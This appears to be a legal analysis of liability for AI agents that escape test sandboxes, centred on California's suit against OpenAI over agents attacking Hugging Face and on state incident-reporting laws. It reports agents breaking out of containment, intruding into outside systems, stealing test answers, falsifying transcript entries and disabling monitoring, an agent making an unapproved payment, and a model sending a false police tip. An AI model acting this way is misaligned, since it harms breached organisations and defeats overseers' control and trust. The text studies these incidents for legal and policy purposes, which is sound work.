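The law on domestic animals may be a better guide. A dog's owner is often strictly liable only after learning that the dog is abnormally dangerous. By analogy, a developer testing an ordinary model could be liable only for negligence, but strictly liable for a model that it knows has broken out before. Under such a rule, strict liability would have applied to OpenAI from 5 July, when responders discovered the compromise. The rule would give developers a reason to retire or retrain a model after its first escape, although some would prefer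 not to learn of an escape because that knowledge would make them strictly liable.

American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would put advanced AI in this category ("ultrahazardous" is the older term). *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against blanket strict liability for AI.

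In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a leak of toxic chemicals from a railway tank car, because reasonable care in maintenance could have prevented it. OpenAI's missed warnings suggest that care would have worked in July too, which makes negligence the more suitable claim. Oddly, a developer that proves it did everything right strengthens the argument that nobody can run such tests safely, and therefore that it should pay even without being negligent.

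Both the animal rules and the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities cover physical harm. They might have mattered a great deal if the agent had shut down a hospital's ventilators. A company that has lost $3 million through expert fees, password changes and missed sales gains almost nothing from a switch to strict liability unless lawmakers also change which losses it can recover.

### Dividing the bill between developer and operator

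Suppose the developer and the operator are different companies. A small firm rents an agent from the developer and tells it to collect suppliers' prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to get them.

The supplier might argue that the firm is liable for the agent as it would be for an employee. But an employer's vicarious liability does not cover a "frolic", when an employee goes off on their own business. Yao applies this distinction to AI. If the agent changes its goals or takes steps the user never approved, he calls this autonomous drift and assigns responsibility to the developer, partly through product liability. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, he asks who controlled the means, as courts do with independent contractors.

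One of Yao's examples is a man who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. Overnight, the agent committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The man had approved the goal but not the payment. Yao would use the log of the man's exchanges with the agent to find where it departed from the task.

Many escapes may not count as drift. The agent that steals price lists is still trying to do its job, like a salesman who bribes a customer to meet a target, and courts often hold employers liable for that. A human employee who goes on a frolic is also personally liable, but an AI agent has no money to pay damages. If a court excuses the firm and then finds that product liability doesn't cover software or economic loss, the supplier gets no compensation.

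The American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of agency law is an obstacle to this whole approach, because it treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. It is simpler to ask what each company should have done. The firm using the AI agent chose it, gave it access and could read its logs. The developer trained it and could restrict what it did for every customer. According to Axios, Lior thinks developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies whose choices contribute to the harm.

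Gabison and Xian support the same result with the economic argument that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. A user often cannot detect or correct a fault in an agent, but a developer cannot foresee every use. Gabison and Xian therefore expect the two sides to share the risk by contract once legislators and courts have decided who is initially liable. Such a contract does not bind the supplier, who never signed it.

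Suppose the supplier has $3 million in recoverable economic losses, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the firm and 10% to the supplier. In California the supplier could collect $2.7 million, its losses minus its own 10% share, from either defendant, which could then claim a contribution from the other. This protects victims when the operator is a start-up that cannot pay, and gives large developers a reason to care who rents their agents.

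Other companies may share liability. Ramakrishnan would also hold a testing firm or cloud provider liable in egregious cases, although he suggests that some should be liable only for gross negligence and that non-profit safety testers should perhaps have immunity. The choice of rule would matter to firms like Irregular, which provided Anthropic's test environments.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

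Suppose a developer's agents escape ten times a year and do $3 million of harm each time, or $30 million in total. Better isolation would prevent all of this harm for $12 million a year, so the developer ought to pay for it. Whether the developer has a financial reason to do so depends on how often victims trace the harm to the developer and win damages.

| Escapes that lead to a successful claim | Damages per claim | Expected yearly cost to the developer | Is isolation worth $12 million to it? |
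|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10 | $3 million | $30 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10 | $3 million | $3 million | No |
| 1 in 10 | $30 million | $30 million | Yes |

If a harm H leads to payment with probability p, the award must be H/p for the developer to face the full cost. If one escape in ten is traced, the award must be ten times the harm. If courts also reject half the traced claims under the rule on economic loss, p falls to 5% and the multiple rises to 20.

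American judges have sometimes accepted this reasoning. In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of $186,000 for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, although each had received only $5,000 in compensation. Judge Richard Posner explained that a wrongdoer who gets caught half the time should pay double.

The formula treats p, the probability of being caught, as fixed, but a developer can influence it. If being caught costs $30 million instead of $3 million, a developer gains ten times as much by hiding an escape. A developer that searches its logs and tells every victim raises p close to one, so it should pay only for the actual harm. Multiplying damages makes sense only for developers that conceal escapes or don't look for them.

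Multiplying damages adds no deterrence once the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 0.2% risk of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its shareholders' expected loss is only $200 million. They would reject a $500 million precaution that removed the risk completely, even if the award were raised to $10 trillion.

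### Weil's proposal: punish the near miss

A developer may be unable to pay for the harm its AI system causes in a catastrophe. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it, while they can still pay.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and recruits patients by deceiving and coercing them. The drug harms 100 people, each of whom loses $100,000, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court finds that using this system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient also receives $20 million in punitive damages. Weil would divert some of the punitive damages to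 an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall for plaintiffs.

The second part of his proposal is compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up the money. The developer would then pay for the risk immediately, even if its managers were recklessly optimistic. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that never has to pay its victims has little reason to buy cover.

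American courts would resist the punitive awards. Weil acknowledges that plaintiffs must normally prove malice or recklessness, which will rarely be possible after an AI accident. California requires clear and convincing evidence, and holds a company liable for punitive damages only if a senior manager took part in or approved the misconduct. Advice from on-call staff to let a test continue would not meet the senior manager requirement.

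A state could change those rules by statute, but not the US Constitution's limits on punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be valid. In Weil's example, the ratio is 200 to one. In 2007 the court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and most potential victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. The best precedent for Weil is from 1993, when the court upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But that potential loss was far easier to estimate than the chance of an AI catastrophe.

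The size of the breached company's award would depend almost entirely on the estimate. If the jury thought the escape had revealed a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, it would add $100 million to the $3 million in compensation. At one in 100,000, it would add $10 million. Experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. One side would cite the agents' restraint at Hugging Face to argue for a low figure, and the other would cite the stolen administrator access to argue for a high one.

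Weil replies that every policy on AI risk rests on such an estimate, and that a jury at least has an actual failure to study. That is a fair answer to a regulator who claims to know better, but it doesn't help a developer that must decide today how much to spend on isolation.

The effect on testing is more worrying. Liability already discourages developers from investigating possible problems, as Ramakrishnan also argues, and the prospect of a huge award when a test causes harm outside the test environment would discourage them further. Courts would need to reduce awards against developers that found the danger through careful testing and reported it.

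Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a disaster less likely. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes basing punitive damages mainly on the kinds of harm whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Sandbox escapes are a good candidate, because stronger containment should reduce both the escapes and the catastrophic risk. Weil concedes that his scheme fails if no smaller accident precedes the catastrophe.

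Weil's proposals for punitive damages and compulsory insurance conflict in some states. California does not let insurers pay punitive damages on a policyholder's behalf, and New York has a similar rule. A compulsory policy there would exclude the awards meant to represent the catastrophic risk, so the insurer would have less reason to monitor that risk. Legislators who adopted his plan would also need to change these rules.

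### The case for negligence alone

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers. Negligence already covers internal tests and stolen models, which product liability does not. It also lets courts consider benefits that developers aren't paid for. If a model helps thousands of companies repair their software, the developer earns only part of that value, and making it pay for every accident could lead it to withhold a useful model. Weil would subsidise the useful work directly and still make developers pay for the harm.

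Negligence can also give a firm that cannot pay in full a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose a $150 million precaution would halve the $100 billion developer's 0.2% risk of catastrophe. Under strict liability, the precaution would lower the developer's expected payment from $200 million to $100 million. That saving is less than the cost of the precaution, so the developer would not take it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution has met its duty and owes nothing if disaster strikes. It would take the precaution because doing so removes the whole $200 million expected payment for $150 million.

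Negligence liability works only if courts know which precautions to demand. As Weil points out, negligence mostly requires developers to follow well-established practices, and nobody has established how to contain a highly capable agent. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for better methods. Judges would also not have to settle a technical dispute about what was reasonable.

Other scholars take positions in between. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that agents resemble traditional products more than most people assume and that tort law needs only targeted changes. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different rules for different applications and harms. Lior favours strict liability for now but told Douglas that she expects a move to negligence as AI acquires safety features comparable to seat belts and airbags.

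Negligence with Ramakrishnan's wider duty is a better rule than strict liability for escapes like the one in July. The warnings make it possible to prove fault, and the wider duty would let the victim recover its costs. Strict liability is more useful when a careful developer's agent finds a flaw nobody knew about and causes serious physical damage. Neither rule deals with a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, so Ramakrishnan is right that governments also need to check safety in advance.

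### What insurers cover

Many existing policies neither include nor exclude AI explicitly, which the industry calls "silent AI". Douglas cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is of this kind. Insurers have therefore taken on risks they may not have priced.

A developer's general liability policy would probably not pay the breached company's claim. The standard American form covers bodily injury and damage to tangible property, and its definition of tangible property excludes electronic data. Verisk, the company that drafts the standard forms, has also offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. It applies to claims arising from any use, development or deployment of AI.

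Cyber insurance and technology errors-and-omissions policies, which cover security failures and faulty professional services, are more promising. In 2024, the insurer Coalition clarified in its cyber policies that they cover security failures caused by AI. Insurers wrote many of these policies for companies that suffer break-ins, so whether a developer's policy covers damage its agent does to a stranger depends on the wording.

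The breached company is more likely to have useful insurance. A typical cyber policy pays for forensic specialists, data recovery and some lost income, whoever the intruder was. After paying, the insurer can usually take over the company's right to sue. The plaintiff in the first big case over an escaped agent may therefore be an insurer, with the money for a long lawsuit and an interest in setting a precedent. But the insurer's claim would have the same weaknesses as the company's, including the rule on economic loss.

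## California v. OpenAI: a state suit for public nuisance and unfair competition

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and a series of other escapes. The economic loss rule, which weakens a breached company's claim, does not block the state's suit, because a state can sue to protect the public without having lost money itself. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which could help prevent another escape.

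### From a warning letter to a lawsuit

The states first responded jointly on 3 August, when Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told him to preserve evidence, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of test from which the agents had escaped (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

The request for evidence covered 11 kinds of material, including records of earlier intrusions and any recommendations for more human monitoring. The attorneys general warned that a court could punish OpenAI for failing to keep it. This was probably the most useful part of the letter, because AI companies delete many logs on a schedule, and a company that keeps doing so after such a warning takes a serious legal risk. Protecting whistleblowers was also sensible. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in May,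 and its members may be the only people who can explain what happened to their warning.

The demand to stop testing had no legal force. OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym and stopped using the research model, but the attorneys general wanted it to end all tests of "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" until it could show that it ran them safely. Full compliance would have made it hard for OpenAI to judge how dangerous a model's hacking skills were.

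Alabama, one of the 15 states, announced a subpoena on 24 August. The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California had not signed the letter. All the signatories were Republicans, and Bonta is a Democrat. He announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

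Other states have sued OpenAI over its products. Florida sued on 1 June, before the break-in. Its suit concerns ChatGPT but also includes a public nuisance claim, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation of the state's consumer law (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida later asked the court to stop the company from developing models without third-party guardrails. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Six of them had signed the August letter, but their suits are mainly about harm to children. California's therefore appears to be the first state suit centred on escapes.

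### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about it. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

The most striking allegation is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of "lost control", which could cover anything from a major break-in to an agent opening a forbidden web page.

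*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes other incidents in the complaint, involving RubyGems (a public library of software packages), the German site DseWiki, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also allegedly took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

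California also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of an escape in the weeks before the July attack, and that it deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during experiments. OpenAI's technical report confirms much of this, including the earlier warnings and the decision to run ExploitGym without the usual filters, so the two sides will argue mainly about how to interpret these facts. Removing the filters is a normal way to measure what a model can do, and it is reasonable if the sandbox is strong enough to make up for their absence.

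California's account differs from that report on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned of it only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to the report, OpenAI made the connection itself on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, and then contacted Hugging Face. Bonta could concede this point without much damage to the case, since the delay was about as long in either version.

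The deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances that it tested models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that OpenAI allegedly never set up the continuous monitoring required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

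OpenAI allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents". If so, Bonta knows roughly how many escapes there were but not how most happened, which makes it hard to say what OpenAI should fix. The lawsuit may help even if it never reaches trial, because the state can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents and make its staff testify under oath.

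### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem (KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He mentioned OpenAI's technical report, the independent report and the company's stronger safeguards. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has found.

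The technical report is unusually detailed, but a company can publish a lot about one escape while disclosing very little about dozens of others. The outside inquiry doesn't fill that gap because it covered less than three weeks and left out OpenAI's safeguards.

Pusateri has a point that OpenAI was singled out. Anthropic's models broke into four organisations, and no state appears to have sued Anthropic. This is a weak legal defence, because a state may choose which company to sue first. It is a stronger criticism of the remedy, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, who may be running equally risky tests.

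Four days before California sued, four non-profits brought a broader private suit under the same consumer statute. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The non-profits want to halt further development of AI models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their request treats the companies equally, but a judge is much less likely to freeze an industry than to order one company to improve its tests.

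OpenAI does not appear to have answered California's complaint in court by early December. A defendant normally has 30 days to respond after being served, and large companies often begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case.

### Whether an escape can be a public nuisance

California law defines a nuisance as anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable.

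Bonta wants to defend, roughly, the public's right to use computers and the internet without paying for protection against AI companies' experiments. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) cites the state's fear that agents could disrupt power grids, emergency services, hospitals and banks.

The attack on Hugging Face alone probably did not interfere with a public right. A company's right to keep intruders off its servers is private, like a householder's right to keep out burglars. The attack might have interfered with a public right if it had shut down a service that thousands of people needed, but Hugging Face found little effect on its customers.

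RubyGems may be a better example for the state. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), California alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages there in May and June, and that the site suspended new registrations from 12 to 16 May. Closing a public software library to new users is a bit like blocking a road. The state would still have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused the suspension.

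California's courts have defined public rights broadly. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The court rejected their argument that each home was private, reasoning that housing is an essential community resource, like water or electricity, and that the public has a right to housing that does not poison children. Bonta can argue that the internet is now such a resource.

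The lead-paint plaintiffs also had to prove that the companies knew of the danger when they promoted the paint. The warnings OpenAI received before it restarted its tests on 7 July would help the state on that point. But the paint was still on the walls when the judge ordered the companies to pay for its removal. The agents have left Hugging Face's servers, so Bonta needs to show that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger. According to KSL, he cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

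Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a much narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. It refused to apply nuisance law to making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It reasoned that harm to many individual patients is not the same as interference with a right they share. The court also said that a manufacturer cannot control its product after selling it, and worried that the company might remain liable forever.

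The decision does not bind California's courts, but OpenAI could use its reasoning about shared rights to argue that the dozens of organisations its agents entered are separate private victims. The reasoning about control favours the state, because OpenAI had not sold the agents and was running them on its own computers, where it could have ended the test. Nuisance law therefore fits an escape during testing better than harm caused by a model that a customer is running. Even so, California's claim will probably fail if the state can prove only the attack on Hugging Face. It needs evidence about the other incidents, which OpenAI has allegedly withheld.

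### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

The Unfair Competition Law forbids "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The state needs to prove only one of these.

A practice is unlawful under the unfair competition law if it breaks some other law. The state could rely on the nuisance itself, or perhaps on SB 53, California's safety law for frontier developers. It could also follow the non-profit LASST and use the computer-access law, but would then have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

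A practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. Some California courts weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy found in existing legislation. Under the first test, the state would do better to challenge particular decisions than to dispute the general value of testing. For example, OpenAI would struggle to explain what the public gained from restarting the tests two days after the company discovered the takeover of an internal service.

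A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on its statements or lost money. The fraud claim is probably California's best. Before the July attack, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mostly in internal coding work. If it promised constant oversight of its experiments, as the state alleges, the promise was misleading.

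OpenAI may argue that its assurances were too general to mislead anyone, or that free-speech law protects them as statements on a matter of public debate. The second argument is weaker in California than elsewhere because the state's Supreme Court held in 2002 that Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which has less protection.

Unfortunately, a win on deception might do little to prevent escapes. A developer could comply by promising less and testing exactly as before.

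### An order to change the tests

An injunction could do more. A judge could require OpenAI to have outsiders try to break its sandbox before each hacking test, to watch the agents live, and to stop a run automatically if an agent reaches an outside network. OpenAI has already promised some similar measures, but it can abandon them. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint says that OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, announced on 25 September, ended on 1 October.

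The order would have to be specific. A general ban on escapes would have the same weakness as the order LASST wants, because the state would have to prove wilful disobedience after each accident. It would be much easier to prove that OpenAI knowingly ran a test without a monitor the judge had ordered. Anyone who intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law faces a further penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

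The court could also order OpenAI to end the nuisance. That order could require the company to search for material like the attack data its agents left on public websites, and to tell the people it affects.

The main difficulty is that the suit could take too long. The lead-paint case began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019, and an AI model may be obsolete within a year. A court could grant a preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial, within months. California's courts make these injunctions easier for public authorities to obtain. If the state is likely to win, they presume that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. Bonta does not appear to have asked for a preliminary injunction yet.

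A settlement may be more practical than an order that a judge writes alone. Few judges know how to isolate an AI agent, and rules that suit today's models may soon be out of date. In a settlement, the two sides could appoint a technical expert to inspect the tests and update the requirements.

### How to count violations

The civil penalties are harder to predict. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation but does not define a violation, so judges decide case by case what counts as one. The table uses figures from the complaint and OpenAI's chronology, except for the last row, which is hypothetical.

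| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| A day between the first internet access (26 May) and OpenAI's discovery of the breach (20 July) | 55 | $137,500 |
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
| An edit to DseWiki | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| An action in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $44 million |
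| A user whom OpenAI misled about safety | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

California seeks penalties from both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so the totals could double.

If each incident counts as one violation, the penalty would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. The outside investigators used free access to its models worth about twice as much. Counting every action would give a more substantial penalty but makes little legal sense, because the statute punishes business practices and the relevant practice was running the test. Most of the 17,600 actions also failed, and their number reflects how fast the agents worked more than how badly OpenAI behaved.

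Appeals courts have upheld penalties calculated by other methods. In 2017 one upheld about $6.8 million against the retailer Overstock for misleading price comparisons. The trial judge had calculated the penalties by the day. In 2022 another upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as brochures, and charged $1,250 for each.

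OpenAI may therefore owe far more for its public statements than for its agents' actions. That would be an odd result for a case about break-ins, and it would mainly give developers a reason to be careful with their marketing. However, the judge can set a lower penalty based on how serious and deliberate the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines.

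The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices but would have trouble identifying any, because the main model in the July attack was a research model that OpenAI did not sell.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California has some leverage over OpenAI that does not depend on either legal theory. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it. Bonta's office supervises charities in California and could have gone to court to oppose the change, but chose not to after OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding.

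Under the memorandum, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's safety committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. OpenAI also committed to staying in California, which makes it harder for the company to escape the state's supervision by moving.

The complaint's title page cites the nuisance and unfair competition statutes but not the memorandum. Bonta could still claim that OpenAI breached the memorandum. He would not have to prove for that claim that an escape interfered with a public right or that anyone was likely to be deceived. As supervisor of charities, he can also ask the Foundation what its safety committee knew before the tests restarted on 7 July. These powers give OpenAI a reason to settle, since it presumably does not want a new dispute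 about whether it is keeping the promises that allowed it to restructure.

The memorandum is less useful for stopping an escape in progress. It mentions halting a release, but the agents escaped during a test. The committee's general power to require safety measures may extend to tests, but it can only act on what staff tell it, and OpenAI's early warnings did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. In a settlement, Bonta could ask OpenAI to report every escape to the committee promptly and to give it explicit power to stop a test.

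## Incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in 2026 and requires AI companies to report serious safety incidents. The state still had to subpoena OpenAI to ask about its agents' escapes. New York and Illinois have passed close copies of the law that take effect on 1 January 2027. A reporting duty can work where lawsuits fail, because nobody has to notice an intrusion from the outside or prove a loss in court. However, all three laws define a reportable incident so narrowly that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

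### What the laws require

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 is officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal. OpenAI restarted its tests the next day.

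The laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face a penalty for failing to.

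| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Limits on scope | No express territorial limit | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at accredited universities | No express territorial limit on incident reports |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
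| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Public access to reports | None | None | None |
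| First anonymised summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

A report can be very short, but it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" describing it. The reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

A developer that trains more efficiently could build a highly capable model below the threshold of 10^26 calculations. It would not have to report that model's escapes, though SB 53 encourages it to. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend any changes to the definition.

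### Whether OpenAI had to report the July intrusion

The three laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
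- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evade control.

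The July intrusion was an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded control, which is the kind of event the law covers. But nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined that category's elements soon after the intrusion and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

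On deception, they note that the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

The falsified transcript entries that the outside investigators reported in August are some evidence of deception. A false entry in a record that the developer uses to check its agents is deceptive in any ordinary sense, even if it concerns only a small experiment. OpenAI could also argue that taking over a service through a software flaw, like picking a lock, defeats a control without deceiving anyone. That argument is weaker for the unauthorised account that responders found on 5 July, if an agent used it to pass as a legitimate user.

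The next element is whether the behaviour occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI might say that it had removed the usual filters and asked its models to attack software, so an unexpected attack was the kind of behaviour the test was meant to elicit. Arnold and Llerena lean towards the opposite view, because the test measured hacking on an assigned task and nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company. The facts from August support their view, because agents had already reached the internet during training runs in May, and the design of a hacking test cannot explain that.

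The hardest element to prove is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential harm, and that an intrusion with limited damage falls far short of mass injury. The agents' restraint at Hugging Face also makes this element harder to prove against OpenAI.

The case for an increased risk is stronger than it looked in July. About 700 agents joined the attack, twice found previously unknown flaws, and gained administrator-level access to some systems of a platform from which many companies download software. A single compromised supplier can cause widespread damage, as in 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread from one Ukrainian accounting program and caused what US officials estimated was about $10 billion in damage. But the law doesn't specify the baseline for an "increased" risk, so OpenAI could argue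 that the incident only revealed a risk it had already assessed.

Assuming that the models exceeded the compute threshold, the facts published in August mean that OpenAI probably had to report the incident, although this could be disputed in court. Without those facts, it arguably did not. But they came out too late to be of much use. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August, before either the company or the outside investigators had published their findings. Arnold and Llerena identified this problem in July. They noted that a developer must know whether its model was deceptive and what that means for future risk before it has to report, even though the report is meant to help the government find out.

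OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it filed a report anyway. Outsiders can't easily check, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests.

The escapes by Anthropic's models are a clearer example of what the laws miss. The models broke into four organisations but apparently did not try to deceive Anthropic, so the deception category probably does not apply. Claude did deceive someone when it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but the law counts only deception of the developer.

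### What a report would have achieved

If OpenAI had treated the takeover it discovered on 5 July as a critical safety incident, California's deadline for reporting it would have been 20 July, a week after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois is therefore an improvement, but only if someone can act on the report.

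From a report with only the required contents, the state would have learned that agents had seized an internal service at OpenAI, but not whether the company planned to restart the test two days later. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report should answer, such as how hard it was to get out of the sandbox, whether similar incidents had happened before, and what safeguards the developer will use when it resumes testing. OpenAI voluntarily answered many of these questions in August. All three laws allow, but do not require, a developer that learns more after reporting to file an amended report.

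California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand logs, question staff or stop a test. The state's Attorney General can issue subpoenas under other laws, but that takes time, and a company may resist, as California alleges OpenAI did.

The most serious omission is that none of the three laws requires a developer to tell the organisation whose computers its agent entered. California and Illinois let officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and New York allows sharing with other government bodies. These provisions do not mention private companies. If OpenAI had reported to California on 15 July, the state would have had no clear authority under SB 53 to give the report to Hugging Face, which did not yet know who was responsible.

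A member of the public can also report an incident, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report. But victims can do this only if they notice the intrusion.

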